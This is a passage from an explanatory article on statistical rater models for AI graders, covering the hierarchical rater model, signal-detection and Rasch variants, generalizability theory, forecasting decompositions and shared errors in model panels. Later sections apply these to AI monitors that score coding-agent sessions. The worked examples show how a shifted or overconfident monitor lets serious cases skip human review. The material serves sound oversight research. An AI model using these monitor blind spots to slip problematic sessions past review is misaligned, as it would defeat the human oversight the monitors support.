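If a rater is very consistent, with ψ close to zero, any φ between −0.5 and 0.5 produces the ideal rating every time, so the data can't narrow φ down any further. The formula also applies the same φ at every level of quality, so it can't describe compression. Patz and colleagues suggest letting φ vary with the ideal rating, positive for weak answers and negative for strong ones.

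Two raters who score the same answers can be enough to estimate each one's scatter. If both use the scale in the same way, and their errors are independent of each other and of quality, the covariance of their scores equals the variance of the answers' quality. Subtracting it from the variance of one rater's scores leaves that rater's error variance. This estimate is imprecise when quality varies much more than the errors do. A third rater helps, because subtracting one rater's scores from another's cancels out quality. The variance of each difference is the sum of two raters' error variances, and three raters provide three such sums, which is enough to solve for three unknowns. With V₁₂ for the variance of the difference between raters 1 and 2, and so on,

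error variance of rater 1 = (V₁₂ + V₁₃ − V₂₃) / 2

If V₁₂ is 0.5, V₁₃ is 0.8 and V₂₃ is 0.9, the error variances of raters 1, 2 and 3 are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. Two ratings per answer are enough, as long as the pairs rotate. In Florida, Raters 12, 13 and 16 marked one question in all three possible pairs.

This calculation goes wrong when graders share mistakes. If graders 1 and 2 are versions of the same language model and misread the same answers, V₁₂ shrinks. Both then look more accurate than they are, and grader 3 looks less accurate than it is.

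The ideal rating is also only a consensus, because the model infers it from the pooled scores. When Patz and colleagues added scores from raters who had marked the test under other arrangements, Rater 36's estimated spread rose from 0.05 to 0.37 and Rater 16's fell from about 0.7 to 0.56. Rater 36 had agreed closely with one group of raters and less closely with another.

### Many graders and few answers

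In the second layer of the hierarchical rater model, the ideal ratings depend on θ, a test-taker's ability. In AI evaluation, θ could be the ability of a system that has written several answers. A Rasch model without this layer treats every rating as independent evidence about θ, even when many graders have scored the same answer.

Suppose 100 graders all score the same three answers from a system. The scores that the system's answers deserve have a standard deviation of 1, and graders add scatter with the same standard deviation. The variance of the overall average is then 1/3 + 1/300, so its standard error is 0.58. Treating the 300 scores as independent would give a standard error of √(2/300), or 0.08. With 100 graders, we can estimate precisely what these three answers deserve, but three answers are too few to show how well the system would do on others.

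The Florida results follow this pattern. Patz and colleagues report ability estimates for five pupils. With two ratings per answer, increasing the number of questions from three to eleven narrowed the average 95 percent interval from 2.5 logits to 1.7. Increasing the ratings per answer from two to six left the average at 1.7.

The hierarchical model also fitted the Florida data far better than the Rasch model. Its Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models, was about 35,200, against 55,700 for the Rasch model. A difference of 10 usually counts as strong evidence. But the hierarchical model adds both the second layer and the individual spreads, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed. Song, LeBeau and Lee (2022) compared the hierarchical model with one that has no rater parameters, using two ratings per answer, and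 found that the hierarchical model consistently estimated ability more accurately.

### Raters as signal detectors

DeCarlo (2010), in *Studies of a Latent Class Signal Detection Model for Constructed Response Scoring*, kept the two layers but replaced the bell curve with a model from signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal from noise. The rater perceives each answer as a point on a line, with some random error, and cutoffs divide the line into scores. A standard form of the model is

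chance of score k or lower = F(cutoff for k − D × ξ)

where F converts log-odds into a probability. D is the rater's *discrimination*, the distance on this line between answers whose ideal ratings differ by one. Suppose the cutoffs lie halfway between neighbouring categories. A rater with a D of 4 then gives an answer from the middle of the scale its ideal rating 76 percent of the time, and a rater with a D of 1 does so only 24 percent of the time.

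Bias appears in the cutoffs. A severe grader has high cutoffs, and a grader who avoids extreme scores has a very low bottom cutoff and a very high top one. The model can therefore describe compression as well as severity and scatter. But it needs more data, because estimating each cutoff requires answers on both sides of it. If a grader has seen almost no weak answers, their scores provide little evidence about the bottom cutoff.

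A single D implies that a rater separates every pair of neighbouring categories equally well. *A Latent Class Signal Detection Model for Rater Scoring* (DeCarlo and Zhou, 2020) drops this assumption. Its model would suit a grader that easily tells failures from passes but can't tell good from excellent. GPT-5 may have had this problem when it scored clock drawings that deserved a 4 or a 5.

Discrimination seems more important to monitor than severity. Park (2011), in *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory*, found that changes in raters' severity barely affected how accurately the model classified answers, while changes in their discrimination affected it more. This makes sense because a model can adjust for a shift in a rater's cutoff but can't restore information the rater no longer provides.

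### A Rasch model with a consistency parameter

Uto and Ueno, in *A generalized many-facet Rasch model and its Bayesian estimation*, instead extend the Rasch equation itself:

log-odds of score k over score k − 1 = consistency × discrimination × (θ − δ − ρ − τₖ)

In this model, each rater has its own consistency and its own thresholds τₖ. Discrimination is a property of the task and measures how strongly differences in ability show up in the work. When consistency and discrimination both equal 1, the model reduces to the earlier Rasch model.

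Inconsistency and centrality both pull mean scores towards the middle, but they affect work of average quality differently. The table uses the five-point scale and thresholds from the previous section. The inconsistent rater has a consistency of 0.5, and the central rater has thresholds twice as far apart.

| Rater | Average score when θ − δ − ρ = 2 | Chance of a 3 when θ − δ − ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
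| Original | 4.48 | 40% |
| Inconsistent | 4.16 | 30% |
| Central | 3.98 | 56% |

Both altered raters score strong work lower than the original rater does. The central rater gives average work more 3s than the original does, and the inconsistent rater gives it fewer. Distinguishing the two therefore requires a sample that includes some average outputs.

The scores alone can't determine every parameter in the equation. For example, doubling every rater's consistency and halving every task's discrimination leaves all the predictions unchanged. Uto and Ueno therefore require the discriminations to multiply to 1 and the difficulties to add up to 0. They also assume that ability follows a bell-shaped distribution.

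A rater's consistency takes more data to estimate than its severity. Uto and Ueno tested this on simulated data in which every rater scored everything. With 30 test-takers, three tasks and five raters, each rater gave 90 scores. The typical error was 0.09 for severity and 0.39 for consistency, whose typical value is 1. With 500 scores per rater, the errors were 0.08 for severity and 0.13 for consistency.

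In another simulation, Uto and Ueno replaced half the scores of six out of ten raters with random ones. Including a consistency parameter in the model cut the typical error in estimated ability from 0.26 to 0.18 standard deviations. Without it, the estimates still correlated at 0.96 with true ability, because each person had 50 scores and much of the noise averaged out. The parameter probably helps more when each output has only two or three scores.

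Uto and Ueno also asked ten students to mark 134 essays in particular ways. The model correctly identified the two told to be strict and the one told to be lenient. Three others could read each essay for at most 15 seconds before grading it, and the model did not flag them as inconsistent. They may have been consistent without reading carefully because a quick look was enough to rank the essays, or because they relied on an obvious feature such as length.

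Uto and Ueno object to the hierarchical model because the number of ideal ratings grows with the number of answers, which can make estimates less accurate. They did not test this objection in their experiments, which left the model out. Their own model treats all ratings of an answer as independent evidence about ability, which is the problem Patz and colleagues identified. The hierarchical model is therefore the safer choice for estimating a system's ability from many graders' scores on a few answers, though the generalised Rasch model is simpler for comparing graders.

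### Splitting score variance by source

*Generalizability theory* asks how much of the variation in scores comes from each source, and how much would remain if an evaluator averaged more graders or more runs. For essays graded several times by several models, it treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + essay + grader + (grader × essay) + run

The grader term is a model's general severity, and the grader × essay term is its departure from that severity on a particular essay. If the terms are independent, their variances add up to the variance of the scores.

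To separate these sources of variance, every grader must score every essay more than once. Differences between one grader's repeated scores for the same essay give the run variance, and differences between graders' averages give the severity variance. The variance left after accounting for essays, graders and runs is the grader × essay interaction. With only one run, this interaction can't be separated from random variation.

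Sunkavalli used this design for the 977 Brazilian essays, with twelve models and three runs. The analysis also has terms for topic because the essays responded to eight topics.

| Source | Variance | Standard deviation (points out of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 836 | 29 |
| Essays on the same topic | 13,716 | 117 |
| Grader | 4,048 | 64 |
| Grader × topic | 245 | 16 |
| Grader × essay | 3,471 | 59 |
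| Repeated run | 1,877 | 43 |

Someone who runs one model several times sees only the last source of error and would estimate a typical error of 43 points for a single score. Adding the grader and grader × essay variances gives 4,048 + 3,471 + 1,877 = 9,396, and the square root of that is 97 points. (The small grader × topic term would raise this to 98.)

Averaging repeated runs shrinks only the run variance. Averaging different graders shrinks all three variances.

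| Scores averaged | Error from runs alone (points) | Error from all three sources (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 grader, 1 run | 43 | 97 |
| 1 grader, 3 runs | 25 | 90 |
| 1 grader, 10 runs | 14 | 88 |
| 3 graders, 1 run each | 25 | 56 |
| 12 graders, 1 run each | 13 | 28 |

After ten runs of one model, the score is very stable, but its error has hardly changed. The variation between runs suggests a 95 percent interval of about 27 points each way, when it should be about 172.

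Lowering a model's *sampling temperature*, which controls how randomly it chooses words, can make the misleading error bar even smaller. Sunkavalli ran the models at a temperature of 0.7, which accounted for 38 to 100 percent of the run variance, depending on the model. At a temperature of 0, one model gave identical scores every time, so the error estimated from repeated runs would have been zero. Yet changing the temperature moved each model's average score by at most 9 points, so the models stayed about as harsh as before.

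Which error to use also depends on what the scores are for. If one model grades every essay and only the ranking matters, its severity cancels out, and the remaining grader × essay and run variances together give an error of 73 points. In generalizability theory, this is the *relative error*, and the 97 points is the *absolute error*, which is the one to use for a pass mark.

These errors describe how far a score lies from the average that many similar graders would give, so they leave out any bias the graders share. The twelve models averaged 88 points below the human scores, and adding more models of the same kind wouldn't close that gap. Twelve models is also a small sample for estimating how much models differ. If they were a random sample with normally distributed severities, the 95 percent confidence interval for the grader standard deviation, estimated at 64 points, would run from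 about 45 to 108.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) adds prompt wording as another source of error. Its example uses simulated scores for 120 short texts by learners of English, from three models with four prompts and five runs each. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt had a typical Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93. But the *generalizability coefficient*, which is the variance between texts divided by the sum of that variance and the relative error variance, was only 0.74 for a single run. Four more runs raised it to 0.78, while a total of four runs across two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

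Kishore also built a preference for long texts into all three models. This increased the variance between texts, which the analysis treated as real differences in quality, so the coefficient went up. Only a comparison with human scores revealed this bias.

An evaluator who always uses the same panel of models can treat those models' particular judgments as part of what the score measures. In Kishore's example, this raises the coefficient for four prompts and three models from 0.93 to 0.98. The higher figure supports only the claim that the same panel would give similar scores again, not that other competent models would.

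### A Bayesian regression for graders

Generalizability theory summarises a whole group of graders. Dubois and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute developed regressions that instead estimate each grader's bias, along with the quality of the systems under test. The regressions use an *ordered logistic* model, which, like Bridge, has a latent score and cutoffs between grades. A Bayesian fit gives a range of plausible values for each bias.

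In the hierarchical version, each grader's bias comes from a distribution for its type, human or AI. This pulls uncertain estimates towards the average for the type. On an ordinary numerical scale, the share of weight on a grader's own average would be

variance of biases / (variance of biases + scatter variance / number of scores)

Suppose biases within a type have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and individual scores have a scatter of 1 point. If a grader's scores average one point above the mean for its type, its estimated bias is 0.5 points after four scores and 0.9 points after 36. The method is therefore useful when some human experts have graded only a few answers.

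The regression can also show why graders disagree. In one example, Krippendorff's alpha was below zero, which normally suggests the graders are useless. Dubois and colleagues used the fitted model to simulate scores with each grader's bias removed, and alpha rose substantially. The graders had mostly agreed about which answers were better but differed in how harshly they scored.

The data are simulated, so they don't show whether real graders disagree mostly because of bias or because of scatter. The basic model also gives every grader the same cutoffs and the same amount of scatter. Its hierarchical version estimates how much biases vary within each type, not how erratic any one grader is. Measuring that would take an extra parameter, such as Uto and Ueno's consistency parameter.

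### Adding the grader's stated confidence

The models described so far estimate how uncertain a rating *should* be. They don't use a grader's stated confidence, so they can't show whether that confidence is right. The hierarchical rater model gives Rater 16 a spread of 0.72 whether the rater reports being certain or guessing.

Checking calibration requires adding each grader's stated confidence as data. The simplest check compares it with the model's estimate of that grader's spread. If Rater 16 stated a standard deviation s of 0.36, the error bars would need to be twice as wide to match the estimate. A fuller method lets the spread depend on s through the earlier variance equation, which here becomes ψ² = c + ds².

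One model from forecasting research uses stated probabilities. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) explains the model's three components with two flips of a fair coin. Forecasters state the probability of two heads, which is 0.25 before they have any information about the flips.

A forecaster who learns the first result says 0 after tails and 0.5 after heads. These forecasts average 0.25, and they vary only because the forecaster has useful *information*. Another forecaster also learns the first result but wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. This forecaster says 0 or 0.6, for an average of 0.3, and the extra 0.05 is *bias*.

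A third forecaster learns the first result and the result of an unrelated toss, and mistakes them for the two tosses that count. This forecaster says 1 if both are heads and 0 otherwise. The average forecast is still 0.25, so there is no bias. The forecasts have a variance of 0.1875 and a covariance with the outcome of 0.0625, and the difference, 0.125, is *noise*. This forecaster is badly overconfident. The two tosses that count both come up heads only half the time after a forecast of 1, and one time in six after a forecast of 0. Noise that a forecaster doesn't know about therefore produces overconfidence without directional bias.

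For real events, the model assumes a hidden value Z* that is above zero when the event happens, and a forecaster's reading of the evidence, Z. Both follow bell curves, and Z* has a variance of 1. The components are then

bias = average of Z − average of Z*

information = covariance of Z and Z*

noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z*

Separating a forecaster's bias, noise and lack of information requires both forecasts and outcomes for many events. It also requires assuming that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. A forecaster who knew about them would correct for them, and the corrected forecasts would look exactly like those of an unbiased, noise-free forecaster with less information. This assumption would be doubtful for an AI grader whose developer had already recalibrated its probabilities.

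Satopää and colleagues applied the model to forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies. They estimated one bias, one level of information and one level of noise for each group of forecasters, so the results don't describe individuals. Training in probability, working in teams and selecting the best forecasters each improved accuracy mainly by reducing noise. This was true even of training meant to reduce bias. In a follow-up, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that simple averaging also works almost entirely by reducing noise.

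## What rater models add to AI oversight

How much a grading error matters depends on what people do with the grades. Most often they use grades to rank AI systems, report an average, apply a safety cut-off, or decide which cases a person should check. The table shows how each kind of error affects each use when one grader scores everything.

| Decision | Shift | Compression | Scatter | Misstated confidence |
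|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking systems | No effect if it is the same for every system | Same order, smaller gaps | Can swap close systems | Can make a close lead look settled |
| Reporting an average | Moves the average by the full shift | Pulls the average towards the middle | Widens the true margin of error | Gives the wrong margin of error |
| Applying a cut-off | Moves cases across it in one direction | Keeps extreme cases from reaching a high or low cut-off | Moves cases across it in both directions | No effect if the rule uses only scores |
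| Sending doubtful cases to people | Sends too many or too few if the rule uses scores | Sends too few if the rule looks for extreme scores | Sends some of the wrong cases | Overconfidence sends too few, underconfidence too many |

Rater models estimate shift, compression and scatter. Stated confidence needs its own check, as the previous section explained.

### A one-point shift in an escalation rule

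In this invented example, a company has records of 10,000 AI agent sessions. A grader scores each session from 1 to 10 for the severity of any problem in it, and an audit has estimated how many sessions at each score contain a serious problem.

| Score | Sessions | Serious cases | Share serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 8,800 | 4 | under 0.1% |
| 5 | 700 | 14 | 2% |
| 6 | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| 7 | 120 | 42 | 35% |
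| 8–10 | 80 | 60 | 75% |

Checking a session costs 1 unit of staff time, and missing a serious case costs 20. A check is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a serious case is above 1/20, or 5 percent, so people should check every session that scores 6 or more. (If they recognised only 80 percent of the serious cases they looked at, the threshold would rise to 6.25 percent.)

Suppose a new version of the grader scores everything one point lower, and the company keeps its cut-off at 6. Only sessions that used to score 7 or more still reach a person.

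| Grader | Sessions checked | Serious cases missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As audited | 500 | 18 | 860 |
| One point lower | 200 | 48 | 1,160 |
| One point higher | 1,200 | 4 | 1,280 |

The downward shift leaves the order of the sessions almost unchanged, and a comparison between two agents would give the same result. But the company misses 48 serious cases instead of 18. Its reviewers also have 60 percent less work, which managers could easily mistake for better behaviour by the agents. Lowering the cut-off to 5 would fully correct this, as long as someone has measured the shift.

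Overconfidence can do similar harm when the grader states a probability that a session is serious. If the grader's log-odds are twice as far from zero as they should be, a session it rates at 1 percent has about a 9 percent chance of being serious. A rule that checks only sessions rated above 5 percent then skips many that people should see. To catch every session whose correct probability is above 5 percent, the rule would need to check those this grader rates above about 0.3 percent.

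### Sixteen models on one severity scale

Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) measured such differences between real graders. Apollo, an AI safety organisation, had 16 models score 2,904 coding-agent sessions from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic and irreversible harm). Apollo used rank correlation to judge how well a model would find the worst 50 sessions, and mean absolute error to judge how well it would work with a fixed cut-off.

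The models had different systematic biases. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to give high severity scores, while Claude models tended to give low ones. Some models also compressed the scale, scoring mild problems too high and severe ones too low. The same model's mean absolute error could differ by up to about 0.9 points between problem types, so a correction fitted to all types may be wrong for each.

The best single models had a rank correlation of about 0.90 with the reference and were off by about 0.9 points on average. That error includes scatter, so it isn't directly comparable to the one-point shift in the example. Averaging GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 reduced the average error to 0.85 points, and the best group of three reached 0.82. Those figures are slightly optimistic, because Apollo Research chose the best groups and measured their accuracy on the same sessions. Running one model repeatedly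 helped much less than adding a different model.

Using several models as raters does not remove the need for an outside reference. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had a rank correlation of 0.93 with each other, higher than any model's correlation with the reference. Their agreement therefore partly reflects shared tendencies and should not be counted as two independent confirmations.

Several models working in stages produced the reference scores. Apollo's researchers adjusted this process until it matched their own view in 99 of 100 cases they checked by hand. The results are good evidence that graders differ from each other, but weaker evidence about which ones are too harsh. They also provide little evidence about the very top of the scale, because only 45 sessions had a reference score of 10.

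### An audit that links people and models

To put people and models on one scale, an evaluator has to plan who scores what. Suppose three model graders and four human auditors are scoring a few thousand outputs on a five-point scale. The models can score everything. A workable plan for the people has two parts:

- All four auditors label the same 40 anchor cases, which cover the whole scale.
- They also label 200 outputs drawn at random. One auditor labels each output, except that every pair of auditors shares ten, which makes 60 outputs with two labels.

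This takes 420 labels, or 105 per auditor. Any two auditors share 50 cases. If each auditor's errors have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the standard error of the difference in their severity is about 0.12. We can also use the shared cases to estimate each auditor's scatter separately, though less precisely.

The anchors can also reveal a change in a grader's version, as described earlier. The random outputs show how common good and bad outputs are now, which the anchors don't show because the evaluator chose them to cover the scale.

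Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five ratings for each output and linkage between raters. In this plan, each anchor gets four human labels, but each random output gets only one or two. This saves effort but makes the quality estimate for each random output less certain.

The statistical model should treat the auditors as raters who make errors. Suppose one auditor is 0.4 points harsher than the other three. If that person labels all the outputs from one system, the system will look 0.4 points worse than it is, and a regression that treats the labels as the truth can't detect the auditor's harshness. A rater model can detect it by comparing the auditors' labels on other cases they share.

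Random assignment removes most of this problem without any model. Each auditor then labels about a quarter of every system's outputs, so the harsh one lowers every average by about 0.1 points and the ranking stays fair. The extra variation adds only 0.03 to a label error variance of 0.36. The rater model is then mainly useful for identifying the harsh auditor, who can receive more training.

Sachdeva and Boudol's hate speech study had strong anchors. It used 70 comments, each with more than 200 human ratings, to place nine models on the human scale. Few evaluators could collect that many ratings, and Sachdeva and Boudol acknowledge that Rasch measurement takes substantial extra work.

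The results also show why the anchors need human labels and a fixed prompt. When the models' own ratings set the scale, the order of the comments was nearly the same as on the human scale, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide moved much further up the scale, so the same number would have meant something different. Reversing the order of the questions made four of the nine models significantly less likely to choose the more hateful of two adjacent answers, lowering their odds of doing so by a factor of between 1.3 and 1.8.

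### Uncertainty from questions and from graders

Evaluators who report a system's average accuracy also have to decide which questions it should represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on all similar questions. A claim about all similar questions needs a wider margin of error, because a different set might have been easier or harder. A clear difference between two systems on one benchmark therefore may not be clear across all similar questions.

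Keller and colleagues analysed 22 AI models on three benchmarks with a generalised linear mixed model, a kind of regression that estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. The regression gave narrower margins of error than simple averages when estimating accuracy on similar questions, but it relies on more assumptions.

The regression also helps an evaluator decide whether to add questions or repeat existing ones. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guidance, compares two tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83 percent. Accuracy varied more from question to question on word problems about tables, and more between attempts at the same question on logic problems. Adding questions is therefore more useful for the word problems, and repeating them for the logic problems.

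Neither step reduces the uncertainty about a grader. Suppose the choice of questions contributes a standard error of 2 points, and uncertainty about the grader's severity contributes 3. The total is √(2² + 3²), or 3.6 points. Quadrupling the number of questions would lower the total only to 3.2 points.

In RAND's work on automated grading, Dev and colleagues found that a single prompt containing the whole rubric usually worked at least as well as more elaborate methods, so evaluators can start with a simple grader. Their results also show how hard it is to generalise from a few graders. On the biology answers, GPT-4.1's average error was 13.4 percent of the scale, compared with 18.7 percent for the three non-experts. This 5.3-point lead fell to 1.5 points and was no longer statistically significant when the regression gave each grader a separate effect.

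That drop doesn't show that most of the lead was spurious, because a regression that gives each grader a separate effect can't also estimate the average difference between people and models. The 1.5 points are probably GPT-4.1's lead over the one non-expert the regression used as its baseline, whose error was 13.7 percent. If so, the other two non-experts averaged 21.2 percent. With differences that large, the average of three people has a standard error of at least 2.5 points, so the study can't establish how GPT-4.1 compares with non-experts in general. A hierarchical regression, which treats the graders as a sample from a larger group, would have included this uncertainty.

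### Rater models or a plain regression

With one grader and good labels, a plain regression of labels on scores is enough. It estimates the shift, the slope and the remaining error, and its predictions are easy to check on new labels. A rater model would estimate more parameters from the same data. Its estimates of the labellers' own errors would depend on having a second label for some cases, and the subtraction described earlier can already use those second labels.

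A rater model is more useful when many graders score overlapping sets of outputs and no single label is certain. Unlike a plain regression on pooled labels, it can then compare graders who scored different outputs, give less weight to erratic graders, and adjust for how severe each system's graders were.

Dubois and colleagues' regression is a good compromise for many evaluators because it estimates the graders' biases and the systems' quality together. The researchers suggest comparing its fit with that of a version without grader effects, and deciding in advance how large a bias can be ignored. A common threshold is 0.18 on the log-odds scale, which changes the odds of a higher score by about a fifth. A bias of that size may be negligible for a ranking but too large for a cut-off that few cases reach.

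Good labels can make the choice of model matter less, even with many graders. Li's study of combined verdicts included the *Dawid–Skene model*, which estimates each grader's error rates from the pattern of votes. After a final correction against labelled cases, it performed about as well as a simpler method that weighted graders by their accuracy on those cases. This is weak evidence because the study's errors are suspiciously low, but the reasoning is sound. Labels can reveal, for example, that a grader is right only 30 percent of the time on two-way choices. Reversing its verdicts then makes it as useful as a grader that is right 70 percent of the time. Without labels, a model has to infer this from the other graders, which works only if most of them are right.

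### Panels that share an error

Rater models usually assume that graders make their mistakes independently once the model has accounted for quality and severity. If k graders have equally large errors, and every pair of errors has a correlation of r, the average of their scores is only as precise as the average of

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent graders. With r = 0.5, three graders are worth 1.5, and even an unlimited number are worth only 2.

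*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority verdict of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. Combining the votes with the Dawid–Skene model or weighting them by accuracy recovered at most 11 percent of the accuracy the panel lost through shared errors. A third of the items were those on which people disagreed most, so some answers counted as errors may be reasonable.

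Disagreement between models only partly identified the panel's mistakes. All nine models agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9 percent of them. Nine independent graders with the same accuracy as the models would almost never all be wrong on the same item. Sending every disagreement to a person would have required human review of the other 681 items and still missed about 29 of the panel's 280 errors.

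Newer and more accurate models can share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. The three models were right 92 percent of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent graders.

Wrong reference labels could explain much of that correlation. If 4 percent of the labels were wrong, three graders with independent errors and a measured accuracy of 92 percent would show a correlation of about 0.43, because they would all seem to fail on the mislabelled pairs. A few wrong labels couldn't explain the results for a second set of pairs, about safety, where the models agreed with the labels only 71 percent of the time and the correlation was 0.60. However, the models and the labellers may have had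 different standards.

It is unclear how much choosing models from different companies helps. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). Apollo Research found the strongest correlations within the Claude and GPT families, up to 0.78, and no comparable pattern among Gemini models. These results may not conflict, because the two studies used different tasks and Hossain and colleagues' only comparison within a company used Gemini.

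Making graders' errors more independent doesn't guarantee a better panel. Adding five weaker models to six leading ones raised the effective number of graders from 1.9 to 3.8, but the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

Shared errors also make comparisons between systems look too certain. In Hossain and colleagues' tests with ten votes from open-weight models, counting every vote as a separate observation gave a significant result in 79 percent of samples from one category, while counting each pair of answers once gave one in 52 percent. On mathematics the two methods almost always agreed, so the size of the problem depends on the task.

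A rater model fitted only to a panel's scores will count a mistake the graders share as a real feature of the output, and adding graders who make the same mistake will narrow the error bars around the wrong answer. To find such mistakes, people have to label some of the cases on which all the graders agree. If the true error rate in those cases were 9 percent, as in Kohli's study, people who labeled 50 of them at random would almost certainly find at least one error. If they found none, the rate could still be as high as about 6 percent.
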